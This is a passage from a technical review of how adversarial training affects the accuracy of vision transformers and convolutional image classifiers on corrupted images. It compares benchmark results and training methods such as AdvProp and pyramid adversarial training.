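Those two networks provide a second test of the claim about transformers, with exact scores. Liu and colleagues write that almost all adversarially trained models lose natural robustness "except for ViT", referring to the average over the ten datasets in their benchmark. Adversarial training raises that average from 34.0 to 35.2 for ViT-S and from 35.8 to 39.1 for ViT-B. On ImageNet-C, it raises ViT-B's score from 34.3 to 36.6 but lowers ViT-S's by 4.2 points.

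Large gains on three of the ten datasets dominate ViT-S's average: 15.6 points on ImageNet-R, 9.9 on sketches and 7.7 on stylised photographs. Adversarial training lowered its results on the other seven, including the ordinary validation images. Networks that rely on shape do better on all three of the datasets where ViT-S improved, and ViT-B gained even more on them. The exception for ViT therefore comes mostly from drawings and stylised pictures, while the evidence for corrupted photographs is one small rise and one larger fall.

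Liu and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples might help ViTs by acting as a form of data augmentation that makes up for their weak built-in assumptions about images. A convolutional network is built to assume that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from the training images, and it can overfit when trained only on ImageNet.

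The conjecture would explain why ViT-B gains and ViT-S does not, since ViT-B has four times as many parameters and can overfit more easily. It also fits the RobustART results, including the gain for the Mixer, which has similarly weak assumptions. It fits the clean accuracy results less well, because augmentation that reduces overfitting should normally improve accuracy on clean images too. Half adversarial training did so in RobustART, but in ARES-Bench the clean accuracy of ViT-B fell from 75.8% to 73.4%.

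### Stronger standard ViTs

If adversarial training helps mainly by preventing overfitting, a standard ViT that avoids overfitting in some other way should not need it. ARES-Bench includes several such ViTs.

| Training | ViT-S clean accuracy | ViT-S corruption score | ViT-B clean accuracy | ViT-B corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ImageNet only | 74.4% | 32.0 | 75.8% | 34.3 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 70.2% | 27.8 | 73.4% | 36.6 |
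| Self-supervised (MAE), then standard | – | – | 83.6% | 49.4 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, then standard | 81.4% | 47.1 | 84.6% | 57.5 |

The standard ViT-B is a weak baseline. Its clean accuracy is about the same as the benchmark's standard ResNet-50 (75.9%), which has less than a third as many parameters. It also gains little from its size, with a corruption score only 2.3 points higher than the standard ViT-S. The same increase in size adds 8.8 points under adversarial training and 10.4 with pre-training on ImageNet-21K. The standard ViT-L is larger still, at 290 million parameters, but has lower clean accuracy than ViT-B (75.2%).

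Adversarially trained ViTs improve more with size than standard ones, which barely improve, and at ViT-B the adversarial version overtakes the standard one. With the ImageNet-21K models as the baseline, the adversarially trained version is behind by a similar amount at both sizes, 19.3 points for ViT-S and 20.9 for ViT-B.

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K uses about 14 million images, which gives the standard model a large advantage unrelated to adversarial training. MAE is a closer comparison. The network first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images without labels, then learns the categories in the ordinary way, so it can learn more from the same images. The MAE version of ViT-B scores 12.8 points more than the adversarially trained one, or about 10 points in corruption accuracy. Adversarial training may well reduce overfitting in ViT-B, but on this evidence it is a poor way to do so if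 the aim is accuracy on corrupted images.

Even the 2.3-point gain over the weak baseline may not come from the adversarial perturbations. The standard ViT-B's low clean accuracy suggests that its training recipe was less effective than the adversarially trained version's, so some of the gain could have come from ordinary augmentation.

### An adversarially trained CrossViT

None of these comparisons involves adversarially training an already strong transformer. In *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, Berrios and Deza (2022) did this to compete in Brain-Score, which rates networks by how closely they match human behaviour in recognition tasks and recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. They chose CrossViT-18†, a transformer that processes the image in two streams with different patch sizes and exchanges information between them.

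A downloaded CrossViT with a clean accuracy of 83.05% was trained for five more epochs in three ways: on adversarial images, on images rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and on images that were both rotated and perturbed. The attack was a single gradient step at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The version trained on rotated and perturbed images took second place in the 2022 competition.

Berrios and Deza expected that a network more like the visual system would also handle common corruptions well, and were surprised when it did not. The table shows their results on ImageNet-C. The last column shows accuracy under a 20-step attack at the training radius.

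| CrossViT-18† | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) | Corruption score | Accuracy under attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 83.05% | 51.0 | 49.0 | 1.1% |
| Rotation | 79.22% | 73.1 | 26.9 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 64.60% | 88.8 | 11.2 | 2.1% |
| Adversarial and rotation | 73.53% | 79.5 | 20.5 | 54.2% |

The version with adversarial training alone is not properly robust. Its accuracy at 2/255 is 59.9% against a one-step attack, 4.2% against a ten-step attack and 2.1% against a twenty-step attack. It learned to withstand the single-step attack used in its training and almost nothing stronger, which is a known failure of single-step training. Its poor corruption score, a fall of almost 38 points, looks like the most damaging result for the view that transformers benefit, but it is weak evidence about adversarial training that works.

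The combined version did become robust, but its corruption score is 28.5 points lower than the downloaded network's. Most of this loss can't be due to adversarial training, because the version trained only on rotated images lost 22.1 points. The rotations may be responsible, or the extra epochs with light augmentation may have undone some of the original recipe's benefit. Berrios and Deza did not include a version trained for five more epochs on ordinary upright images, which would have separated these two explanations.

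The fairest comparison is therefore between the rotation version and the combined version. Adding adversarial perturbations raised the mCE from 73.1 to 79.5, a loss of roughly 5 points of accuracy on corrupted images. About 80% of that rise comes from two corruptions, fog and contrast, where the combined network makes more errors than AlexNet. The adversarially trained ResNets that Rusak and colleagues tested had their largest losses on the same two. Without fog and contrast, the average corruption error of the two CrossViTs differs by only 1.5 points. The comparison isn't perfect, since the combined version was also trained with a quarter of its images turned grey.

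The CrossViT results show no sign that adversarial training helps transformers, but the evidence of harm is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Adversarial training at half the usual radius moderately lowered the corruption score of a transformer that was strong to begin with.

### Transformers, weak baselines or a small radius

The benefit does not extend to transformers in general. ViT-S and CrossViT both lost corruption accuracy, as did the Swins and XCiTs in ARES-Bench. Architecture still seems to matter. Under RobustART's aligned settings, the same adversarial training lowered the scores of four convolutional networks and slightly raised those of the ViT and the Mixer. The most likely reason is that a light training recipe leaves more room for improvement in a network with weak built-in assumptions.

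A weakly trained baseline explains most of the gains. ViT-B and the Mixer improved under a training recipe that suits them badly, and the standard ViT-B was no more accurate than a ResNet-50. The adversarially trained ViT-B is far less accurate than a ViT-B pretrained with MAE or on ImageNet-21K. ViT-S is a partial exception, because its standard version is also weak but adversarial training made it worse. It may have had less overfitting to correct because it is smaller, but a single pair of networks can't establish that.

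Scores also rose over weak baselines at 4/255, at 8/255 and, with clean images in every batch, at 16/255, so a small radius is not necessary for such a gain. CrossViT's score fell even at 2/255. The gain hardest to explain by a weak baseline is that of ViT-B/16 with the optimal recipe, at 0.5/255. That run combined a very small radius with clean images in every batch, and Tang and colleagues did not try the same combination on a convolutional network with an equally strong recipe. If a ResNet also improved under those conditions, the gain would be due to the mild perturbations rather than the transformer.

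## The case that the size and use of the perturbation decide the outcome

Convolutional networks can also gain corruption accuracy from adversarial training if the perturbations are mild enough. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) argued in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier studies had tested the wrong networks. Rusak and colleagues, for example, had tested downloaded models without trying other perturbation radii. When Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius for corruption accuracy, the best values were far below the usual ones. Other researchers have kept larger perturbations but changed how training uses them, and report bigger gains on ImageNet-C.

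### Tuning the radius on small datasets

Kireev and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet category at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. They used this subset because training a separate network for each radius on all 1,000 categories would have taken too much compute. Their main network was PreAct ResNet-18, a small network with 18 layers. They also tried the larger WideResNet-28-10, but only on CIFAR-10, where L2 adversarial training raised its corruption accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%. The study has no results for transformers or the full ImageNet, and its ImageNet-100 networks were all small.

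The search on ImageNet-100 covered L-infinity radii from 0.01/255 to 4/255 and L2 radii from 0.02 to 0.2. The attack took a single gradient step, which works well at small radii, but used ten steps for the largest radii on CIFAR-10. Augmentation was limited to flips and crops so that nothing in training resembled the test corruptions. The table gives the result at the best radius for each norm. Its last two rows show a perceptual variant of the method and training with Gaussian noise on half the images.

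| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, perceptual | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise on half | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

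On CIFAR-10, the best radii were 1/255 under L-infinity and 0.1 under L2, and both raised corruption accuracy by more than 8 points. At 8/255, the usual radius for that dataset, corruption accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below standard training, so testing only that radius would not have shown the benefit. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports a similar rise and fall for noise. Its ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise rose from 51.3% with standard training to 84.6% at a radius of 3, then fell to 73.2% at 12.

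The gains on ImageNet-100 are much smaller, at 0.2 points for L-infinity and 0.9 for L2. Kireev and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds only for the perceptual variant on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points. If ImageNet-100 varies about as much, the L-infinity gain could easily be chance, while the L2 gain is probably real. The team chose the radii on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the method's accuracy, but choosing them on the four validation corruptions gave the same test accuracies.

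The L2 gain comes from the more severe corruptions. At the mildest severity the L2 network is 0.8 points behind the standard one, and at the strongest it is 2.5 points ahead. ARES-Bench reported a similar pattern at 4/255, where the adversarially trained networks performed relatively better as severity increased.

Kireev and colleagues extended each search range until the best value was no longer at its edge, so the best L2 radius on ImageNet-100 must have been 0.05 or 0.1. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1, spread evenly over an ImageNet-100 image, changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. Training at this radius is very close to standard training, and clean accuracy hardly changes.

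### Why a small radius might help

Kireev and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in corruption accuracy to a trade-off. A larger perturbation radius makes the network less sensitive to changes in the image but also lowers its clean accuracy. Beyond some point, the loss of clean accuracy lowers corruption accuracy too.

It is harder to explain why such tiny perturbations help at all, since the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10's corrupted test set has an average L2 length of 2.2 to 5.3, at least 20 times the best training radius. Kireev and colleagues use an argument from Ford and colleagues that adversarial training pushes away the nearest point at which the network changes its answer, and that this tends to push the decision boundary away in random directions too. The argument fits noise best, and Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their setting, with many kinds of corruption, is more complicated.

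They also asked why adversarial training should beat random noise, which takes less compute. In an image with $d$ values, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the network trains at one distance from the original image and can overfit to it. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every training image lowered corruption accuracy to 46.7%, while adding it to only half of them raised accuracy to 55.2%. Adversarial training at a small radius didn't have this problem, and adding clean images to the batch on CIFAR-10 didn't help.

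Half-noise training beat every purely adversarial method on ImageNet-100 by more than 6 points. It trains on one of the test corruptions, but AugMix reached 52.3% without training on any of them.

### A perceptual distance

L2 did better than L-infinity on both datasets, so the choice of distance seems to matter. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which researchers designed to match human judgements of how similar two images look. It compares the activations that the images produce inside a network:

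$$d_{LPIPS}(x, x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l \,\|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is the weight of that layer. Shifting a photograph slightly can produce a large L2 distance even though the picture looks the same. LPIPS is less affected by such changes.

An attack limited by LPIPS is expensive, because no formula projects an image back into the allowed region. Laidlaw and colleagues had approximated it with ten-step attacks, which took 120 hours on four graphics processors to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. Kireev and colleagues avoid the projection by perturbing the activations directly, whether or not any real image could produce them. They call this relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). One training step works as follows:

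1. The algorithm runs the clean image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and to the activations at five points further in.
2. It rescales each gradient to a fixed length $\varepsilon_l = \varepsilon\, d_l / (l\, d_{in})$. Here $d_l$ counts the activations at layer $l$ and $d_{in}$ counts the values in the image, so deeper layers and layers with fewer activations get smaller perturbations.
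3. It runs the image through again and adds each rescaled gradient at its own layer, so that later layers receive the effects of the earlier perturbations as well as their own.
4. It updates the weights to lower the loss of this second, perturbed pass.

This takes 6.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.8 for ordinary adversarial training and 3.9 for standard training. On ImageNet-100, RLAT beats standard training at every severity, by 1.3 points on average. Adding RLAT to AugMix raises corruption accuracy from 52.3% to 54.8%, and adding it to Rusak and colleagues' learned noise raises accuracy from 57.7% to 58.3%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that small adversarial perturbations provide some robustness that these augmentations don't.

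### Corruption accuracy across the released ResNet-50s

Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, which differ only in the perturbations used in training, allow the same test on the full ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured all of them on one system with identical image processing. They averaged accuracy over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus the four validation corruptions, so their figures differ slightly from other published ones. The table omits only the smallest L2 radius, 0.01.

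| Norm | Radius | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Difference from standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 (standard) | 75.81% | 40.90% | – |
| L2 | 0.03 | 75.77% | 42.13% | +1.2 |
| L2 | 0.05 | 75.58% | 41.66% | +0.8 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 74.79% | 41.91% | +1.0 |
| L2 | 0.25 | 74.14% | 42.02% | +1.1 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 73.17% | 40.82% | −0.1 |
| L2 | 1 | 70.42% | 38.79% | −2.1 |
| L2 | 3 | 62.83% | 34.60% | −6.3 |
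| L2 | 5 | 56.14% | 30.65% | −10.3 |
| L-infinity | 0.5/255 | 73.74% | 40.11% | −0.8 |
| L-infinity | 1/255 | 72.04% | 38.82% | −2.1 |
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 69.09% | 37.49% | −3.4 |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 63.87% | 33.71% | −7.2 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 54.53% | 28.78% | −12.1 |

Under L2, corruption accuracy peaks at a radius of 0.03 and stays nearly flat up to 0.25. It drops below the standard network's accuracy just before 0.5 and then falls steadily. The plateau is probably not due to chance. All four networks on it also beat another public standard ResNet-50, which scores 41.12% in the same test, and the best L2 radii on ImageNet-100 fall within the same range.

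Under L-infinity training, accuracy has no peak and every released network scores below the standard one, possibly because even the smallest radius, 0.5/255, is too large. Changing all 150,528 values by that amount produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.76, which is past the L2 crossing point. A much smaller L-infinity radius might give a small gain, but no released network uses one.

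These results support Kireev and colleagues' claim that the perturbation radius determines whether adversarial training helps or hurts accuracy on corrupted images, but the gains are small. The best adversarially trained network scores 1.2 points above standard training, while training at the usual radius of 4/255 lowers accuracy by 7.2 points. In the same test, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scores 50.77%, almost 10 points above standard training.

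The results also fit their explanation fairly well. At every radius in the table, the network's corruption accuracy is between 53% and 57% of its clean accuracy, compared with 54% for the standard network. If the 4/255 network had matched the standard network's ratio, it would have scored 34.5% on corrupted images, so its lower clean accuracy accounts for about 6.4 points of the 7.2-point gap in corruption accuracy between the two.

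The networks on the plateau do gain some resistance to attack. Gavrikov and Keuper ran a 40-step attack at 0.5/255 and measured 18.88% accuracy for the standard network, 61.23% for the network trained with L2 radius 0.25, and 61.22% for the 4/255 network. But this attack has only an eighth of the usual radius. A full 4/255 attack can produce perturbations with an L2 length of 6.1, about 24 times the L2 network's training radius, and resistance to attacks doesn't normally extend far beyond the training radius. The networks that gain corruption accuracy would therefore probably fail the usual test of adversarial accuracy.

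### AdvProp and separate normalisation statistics

The other way to keep clean accuracy is to keep clean images in training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, did this with a method called AdvProp, which treats adversarial examples as extra training data. (Cihang Xie also led the work on the denoising ResNet-152 that Rusak and colleagues tested.)

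AdvProp changes how the network uses batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales its input features using their mean and variance over the current batch, and stores running averages of these statistics for test time. Xie and colleagues suspected that clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so averages from mixed batches would suit neither. They gave the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers for the perturbed images, while both kinds of image share all the other weights.

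In each training step, the algorithm attacks the network through the auxiliary layers to create a perturbed copy of the batch. It then computes the loss of the clean batch through the main layers and the loss of the perturbed batch through the auxiliary layers, and updates the weights to lower the sum of the two losses. After training, the network classifies every image using only the main layers.

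Xie and colleagues used AdvProp to train eight sizes of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, with L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 4/255. All eight had lower mCE than the standard versions, which already used AutoAugment, by between 2.1 and 7.0 points. For the largest, EfficientNet-B7, mCE fell from 59.4 to 52.9, a gain of roughly 5 points in corruption accuracy, and clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%.

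Part of this gain doesn't depend on the separate statistics. When Xie and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed images at 4/255 without the auxiliary layers, B7 reached an mCE of 56.0, and the next size down, B6, improved from 60.6 to 55.8. Adding the auxiliary layers lowered mCE by a further 3.1 points for B7 and 2.2 for B6. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found almost no difference between AdvProp (82.9%) and plain adversarial training at a well-chosen radius (82.7%).

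*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) provides further evidence that normalisation statistics matter on corrupted images. It re-estimated them for MadryLab's robust ResNet-50s without retraining. Corruption accuracy rose from 31.1% to 46.9% for the network with L2 radius 3, and from 23.8% to 38.1% for the one at 8/255. Re-estimation can also help standard networks, so these gains don't show that the corruption gap between robust and standard networks shrinks.

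Attempts to reproduce AdvProp on ResNet-50 have mostly succeeded. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a gain of 6.5 points on ImageNet-C over standard training. In *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured an mCE of 70.8 for the official AdvProp network, compared with the usual 76.7 for a standard one. Their own reimplementation scored 77.6, slightly worse than the standard network, so the benefit seems to depend on details of the training.

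### Pyramid Adversarial Training

Vision transformers normally have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not carry over to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, kept the idea of training on clean and perturbed images together but changed the perturbation. An attack on single pixels can destroy the object if it has a large radius. A change in brightness can be just as large in L2 terms and leave the object easy to recognise. Their attack therefore makes large changes at a coarse scale and small ones at a fine scale:

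$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x + \sum_{s \in \{32,\,16,\,1\}} m_s\,\delta_s\right), \qquad \|\delta_s\|_\infty \le \tfrac{6}{255}$$

At scale $s$, all pixels in an $s$ by $s$ square share the same change. The multipliers $m_s$ are 20, 10 and 1 for scales 32, 16 and 1, so the attack can shift each colour value by up to 120, 60 and 6 steps respectively. The attack pushes the network towards a randomly chosen label. If it only pushed the network away from the right label, the perturbation could reveal that label, and the network would learn to classify the perturbation instead of the picture.

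Herrmann and colleagues also had to adapt dropout, which switches off random units during training, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Adversarial training usually disables both for the perturbed images. Their method, matched dropout, applies the same random choices to an image and its perturbed copy. The table shows their results for ViT-B/16. All versions use RandAugment, and those trained with perturbations add the loss on perturbed images to the clean loss.

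| Added to standard training | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.92% | 52.46 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72% | 52.83 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% | 52.49 |
| Adversarial pixel perturbations, 4/255 | 80.42% | 47.68 |
| Adversarial pyramid perturbations | 81.71% | 44.99 |
| Adversarial pixel, dropout on clean images only | 79.35% | 51.45 |
| Adversarial pyramid, dropout on clean images only | 79.43% | 54.70 |

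The pyramid version improves mCE by 7.5 points, or about 6 points of accuracy on corrupted images. Random noise of the same shape has no effect, so the gain comes from the search for harmful perturbations. The gain is fragile, since without matched dropout the pyramid version is worse than the baseline.

The row for ordinary pixel perturbations matters most for the dispute about transformers. RobustART's well-trained ViT had improved only at a radius of 0.5/255, which left open whether a larger radius would also work. In this row, a ViT with a strong recipe improves by 4.8 mCE points at 4/255, as long as clean images stay in the loss. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain, because Herrmann and colleagues say that longer standard training does not improve this baseline.

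Models other than transformers also gain. On a ResNet-50 with separate normalisation statistics, mCE fell from 74.9 to 66.9 with pixel perturbations and to 66.8 with pyramid perturbations. An MLP-Mixer gained less than 1 point from pixel perturbations but 5.6 from pyramid perturbations.

### Discrete adversarial training

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, observed that adversarial training often improves language models and suspected that this is because text is discrete. An adversarial sentence may contain a typing error that a person could make, while an adversarial image contains patterns that no camera would produce. So they used VQGAN, an image generator, to give images something like a vocabulary. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and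 its decoder draws an image from the result.

Each training step passes the image through VQGAN, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the reconstruction, and adds a multiple of that gradient to the original image. It then passes the perturbed image through VQGAN and trains the classifier on the output. Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through VQGAN as well, which would more than triple the memory and computation, so the method uses the gradient at the reconstruction as an approximation.

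The method sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, but the second pass through VQGAN brings the attacked image closer to a natural picture. In a ResNet-50, Mao and colleagues found that these images had normalisation statistics closer to those of clean images than ordinary adversarial examples did. This may explain why their basic algorithm can train on perturbed images alone without losing clean accuracy.

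| Network | mCE before | mCE after | Accuracy under FGSM before | Accuracy under FGSM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.70 | 74.16 | 12.2% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.55 | 50.82 | 27.1% | 35.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.50 | 44.65 | 44.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-H, pre-trained with MAE | 33.92 | 31.40 | 60.2% | 63.8% |

Clean accuracy rose for all four models. ViT-B/16 improved the most on corrupted images, with mCE falling by almost 10 points (about 8 points of accuracy). The later EasyRobust version of the same network has a similar mCE of 45.59. ResNet-50 gained 2.5 points, much less than it gains from AdvProp or pyramid perturbations.

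### Are these networks adversarially robust?

None of these results comes with an AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. Xie and colleagues report no accuracy under any attack. Their finished networks might do poorly, because the attacks in training went through the auxiliary layers, which those networks don't use. Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness is not their concern. Mao and colleagues test it, but the FGSM attack in their main comparison takes only one gradient step. A standard ViT-B/16 already classifies 44% of images correctly under that attack, and the CrossViT that Berrios and Deza trained shows how misleading one-step attacks can be. EasyRobust reports AutoAttack results only for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

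The gains don't contradict the drops in accuracy in ARES-Bench, because the three methods that produced them use different training objectives from the models that lost accuracy. AdvProp and the pyramid method also include the loss on clean images in their objective, so a network can do well by being very accurate on those and only moderately accurate on perturbed ones. Discrete adversarial training has no fixed perturbation radius. All three methods work as a kind of data augmentation.

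Training on images with perturbations of 4/255 alongside clean images raised the corruption accuracy of a well-trained ViT-B/16 by nearly 4 points, so perturbations of that size can't be harmful in themselves. Ordinary adversarial training must lower corruption accuracy either because the network never sees a clean image or because becoming robust at 4/255 itself reduces that accuracy.

Running AutoAttack on Herrmann and colleagues' pixel-trained ViT-B/16 would help separate these two explanations. The ordinary adversarially trained ViT-B/16 in EasyRobust has 43.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 70.6% clean accuracy. If the pixel-trained network came close to 43%, a strongly robust transformer could also be better than its standard version on corrupted images. I don't expect the pixel-trained network to come that close, because its clean accuracy is almost 10 points higher and clean accuracy falls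 steadily as the perturbation radius grows in Salman and colleagues' networks.

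## Which standard model is the fair comparison

An adversarially trained network can look better or worse than a standard network on corrupted images, depending on which standard network it is compared with. After adversarial training, ConvNeXt-L, the largest ConvNeXt in ARES-Bench, has 78.1% clean accuracy and a corruption score of 40.7. That score is 10 points higher than that of the standard ResNet-152 (30.7), which has almost the same clean accuracy (78.2%), but 14.7 points lower than that of the standard ConvNeXt-L (55.4).

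Researchers use three kinds of comparison, and each answers a different question.

| What the two models share | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How much accuracy does a user give up by choosing the robust version of a network? | Most pairs in ARES-Bench |
| Clean accuracy | Is the robust network more accurate on corrupted images than its clean accuracy would suggest? | Robust ConvNeXt-L and standard ResNet-152 |
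| Architecture and training recipe | What do the adversarial perturbations change? | Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s |

The fairest test of adversarial training as a method is to compare it with a standard model that has the same architecture and training recipe, so that only the perturbations differ. This comparison is also the rarest on ImageNet, because it usually requires training a second large network just for that purpose. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of models with the same architecture but different training recipes. Standard models with pre-training would be even harder to match, but they have also learned from more data.

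### Equal clean accuracy

Comparing the robust ConvNeXt-L with ResNet-152 credits adversarial training with a gain that comes from ConvNeXt's better, much newer architecture. With standard training, ConvNeXt-L scores 24.7 points higher than ResNet-152. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's score by 14.7 points, which leaves it 10 points ahead.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so a standard network with equal clean accuracy nearly always has a weaker architecture or a weaker training recipe. The result also depends heavily on which matching network the researcher picks. The adversarially trained Swin-S has 75.8% clean accuracy and a corruption score of 37.1. In ARES-Bench, two standard networks match its clean accuracy almost exactly, but ResNet-50 has a corruption score of 23.3 and the weakly trained ViT-B has 34.3. The robust Swin-S therefore leads ResNet-50 by 13.8 points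 and ViT-B by only 2.8.

A user choosing a network has little reason to match clean accuracy this way, because the standard Swin-S is better than all three on both clean and corrupted images. Matching is more useful for studying how corruption reduces accuracy. If two networks have the same clean accuracy and one loses less of it under corruption, something other than general accuracy must explain the difference.

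### Splitting the corruption gap

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on all images, so even when two models share an architecture, part of the accuracy gap between them on corrupted images may just be the loss of accuracy on clean images. A simple correction is to subtract the loss on clean images from the gap on corrupted images and call the remainder the extra loss.

Liu and colleagues report corruption scores, so the gap first needs converting to points of accuracy. Multiplying by AlexNet's average error, 78.88%, gives an approximate figure. For ConvNeXt-L the calculation is

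$$\underbrace{0.7888 \times (55.4 - 40.7)}_{\text{corruption gap} \,\approx\, 11.6} \;-\; \underbrace{(84.3 - 78.1)}_{\text{clean loss} \,=\, 6.2} \;\approx\; 5.4$$

About half of ConvNeXt-L's gap on corrupted images therefore matches its loss of clean accuracy, and about 5.4 points are extra. ResNet-50's gap is about 6.3 points, which is smaller than its 9.8-point loss of clean accuracy, because corruption lowers the robust model's accuracy by about 33 points and the standard model's by about 36.

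| Network | Loss of clean accuracy | Corruption gap in accuracy (approximate) | Extra loss (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.8 | 6.3 | −3.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 5.8 | 5.0 | −0.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT-S | 4.2 | 3.3 | −0.9 |
| Swin-B | 6.6 | 5.0 | −1.6 |

The conversion can be off by a point or more, so the values for ResNet-152, ViT-S and Swin-B can be treated as close to zero. In those networks, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones.

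Adversarial training seems to lower ConvNeXt's corruption score more than Swin's because the standard ConvNeXt is unusually good on corrupted images. The standard ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B have similar clean accuracies, 83.8% and 83.4%, but ConvNeXt-B's corruption score is 7.6 points higher. After adversarial training, their corruption scores are nearly equal, at 38.8 and 39.3.

The split also relies on the assumption that each point of clean accuracy lost lowers corruption accuracy by one point. If the loss should instead be proportional, ResNet-50 no longer looks better after adversarial training. The standard version keeps about 52% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, and the robust version keeps about 50%. For ConvNeXt-L, this share drops from 77% to 68%, so under either assumption it loses more corruption accuracy than its lower clean accuracy explains.

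### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on the ordinary validation images and on many altered or newly collected test sets. For each altered test set, they used the 78 standard models to fit a line that predicts accuracy on that set from clean accuracy. They fitted the line on a logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

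The line gives an expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ for a standard model with clean accuracy $x$. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues explain the need for this measure with two imaginary models. One model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original images to 75% on the altered ones, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the altered images, but they would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points instead of 14.

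They recognised that effective robustness alone does not make a method useful, because a method could lower accuracy on both test sets and still raise $\rho$ if clean accuracy fell far enough. They therefore added relative robustness, which is the altered model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the original model's. On corrupted images, this is the corruption gap with its sign reversed. In their view, a useful method should make both measures positive.

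Adversarially trained networks tend to pass the first test but fail the second. The accuracies in the table are from Taori and colleagues, and are averages over 38 tests covering 20 corruptions. Most corruptions were tested twice, once applied directly and once using corrupted images saved as JPEGs, so the averages differ slightly from ordinary ImageNet-C results.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Corruption accuracy of a standard network with similar clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy of the standard version |
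|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.42% | 32.37% | 23.58% (ShuffleNetV2 x0.5, 60.55% clean) | 41.59% |
| ResNet-50, L2 radius 3 | 57.90% | 31.83% | 20.18% (SqueezeNet 1.1, 58.18% clean) | 41.59% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 65.32% | 37.97% | 27.90% (MNASNet 0.5, 67.60% clean) | 47.81% |

On synthetic corruptions, each robust network beats the standard network of similar clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points but trails the standard version of its own architecture by 9 to 10. The same pattern appears on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which tests whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring video frames. Adversarially robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on that test, while the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

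Taori and colleagues also ranked models by effective robustness on ImageNet-C. They left out the adversarially robust models with low clean accuracy, which suggests that some of these would have ranked near the top. Among the rest, a ResNet-50 trained with the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix came first at 14.2 points. But their "adversarially robust" group also includes networks trained on Gaussian noise, such as one with 53.12% accuracy on clean images and 34.93% on corrupted ones. ImageNet-C includes noise corruptions, so the highest values in that group may have little to do with adversarial perturbations.

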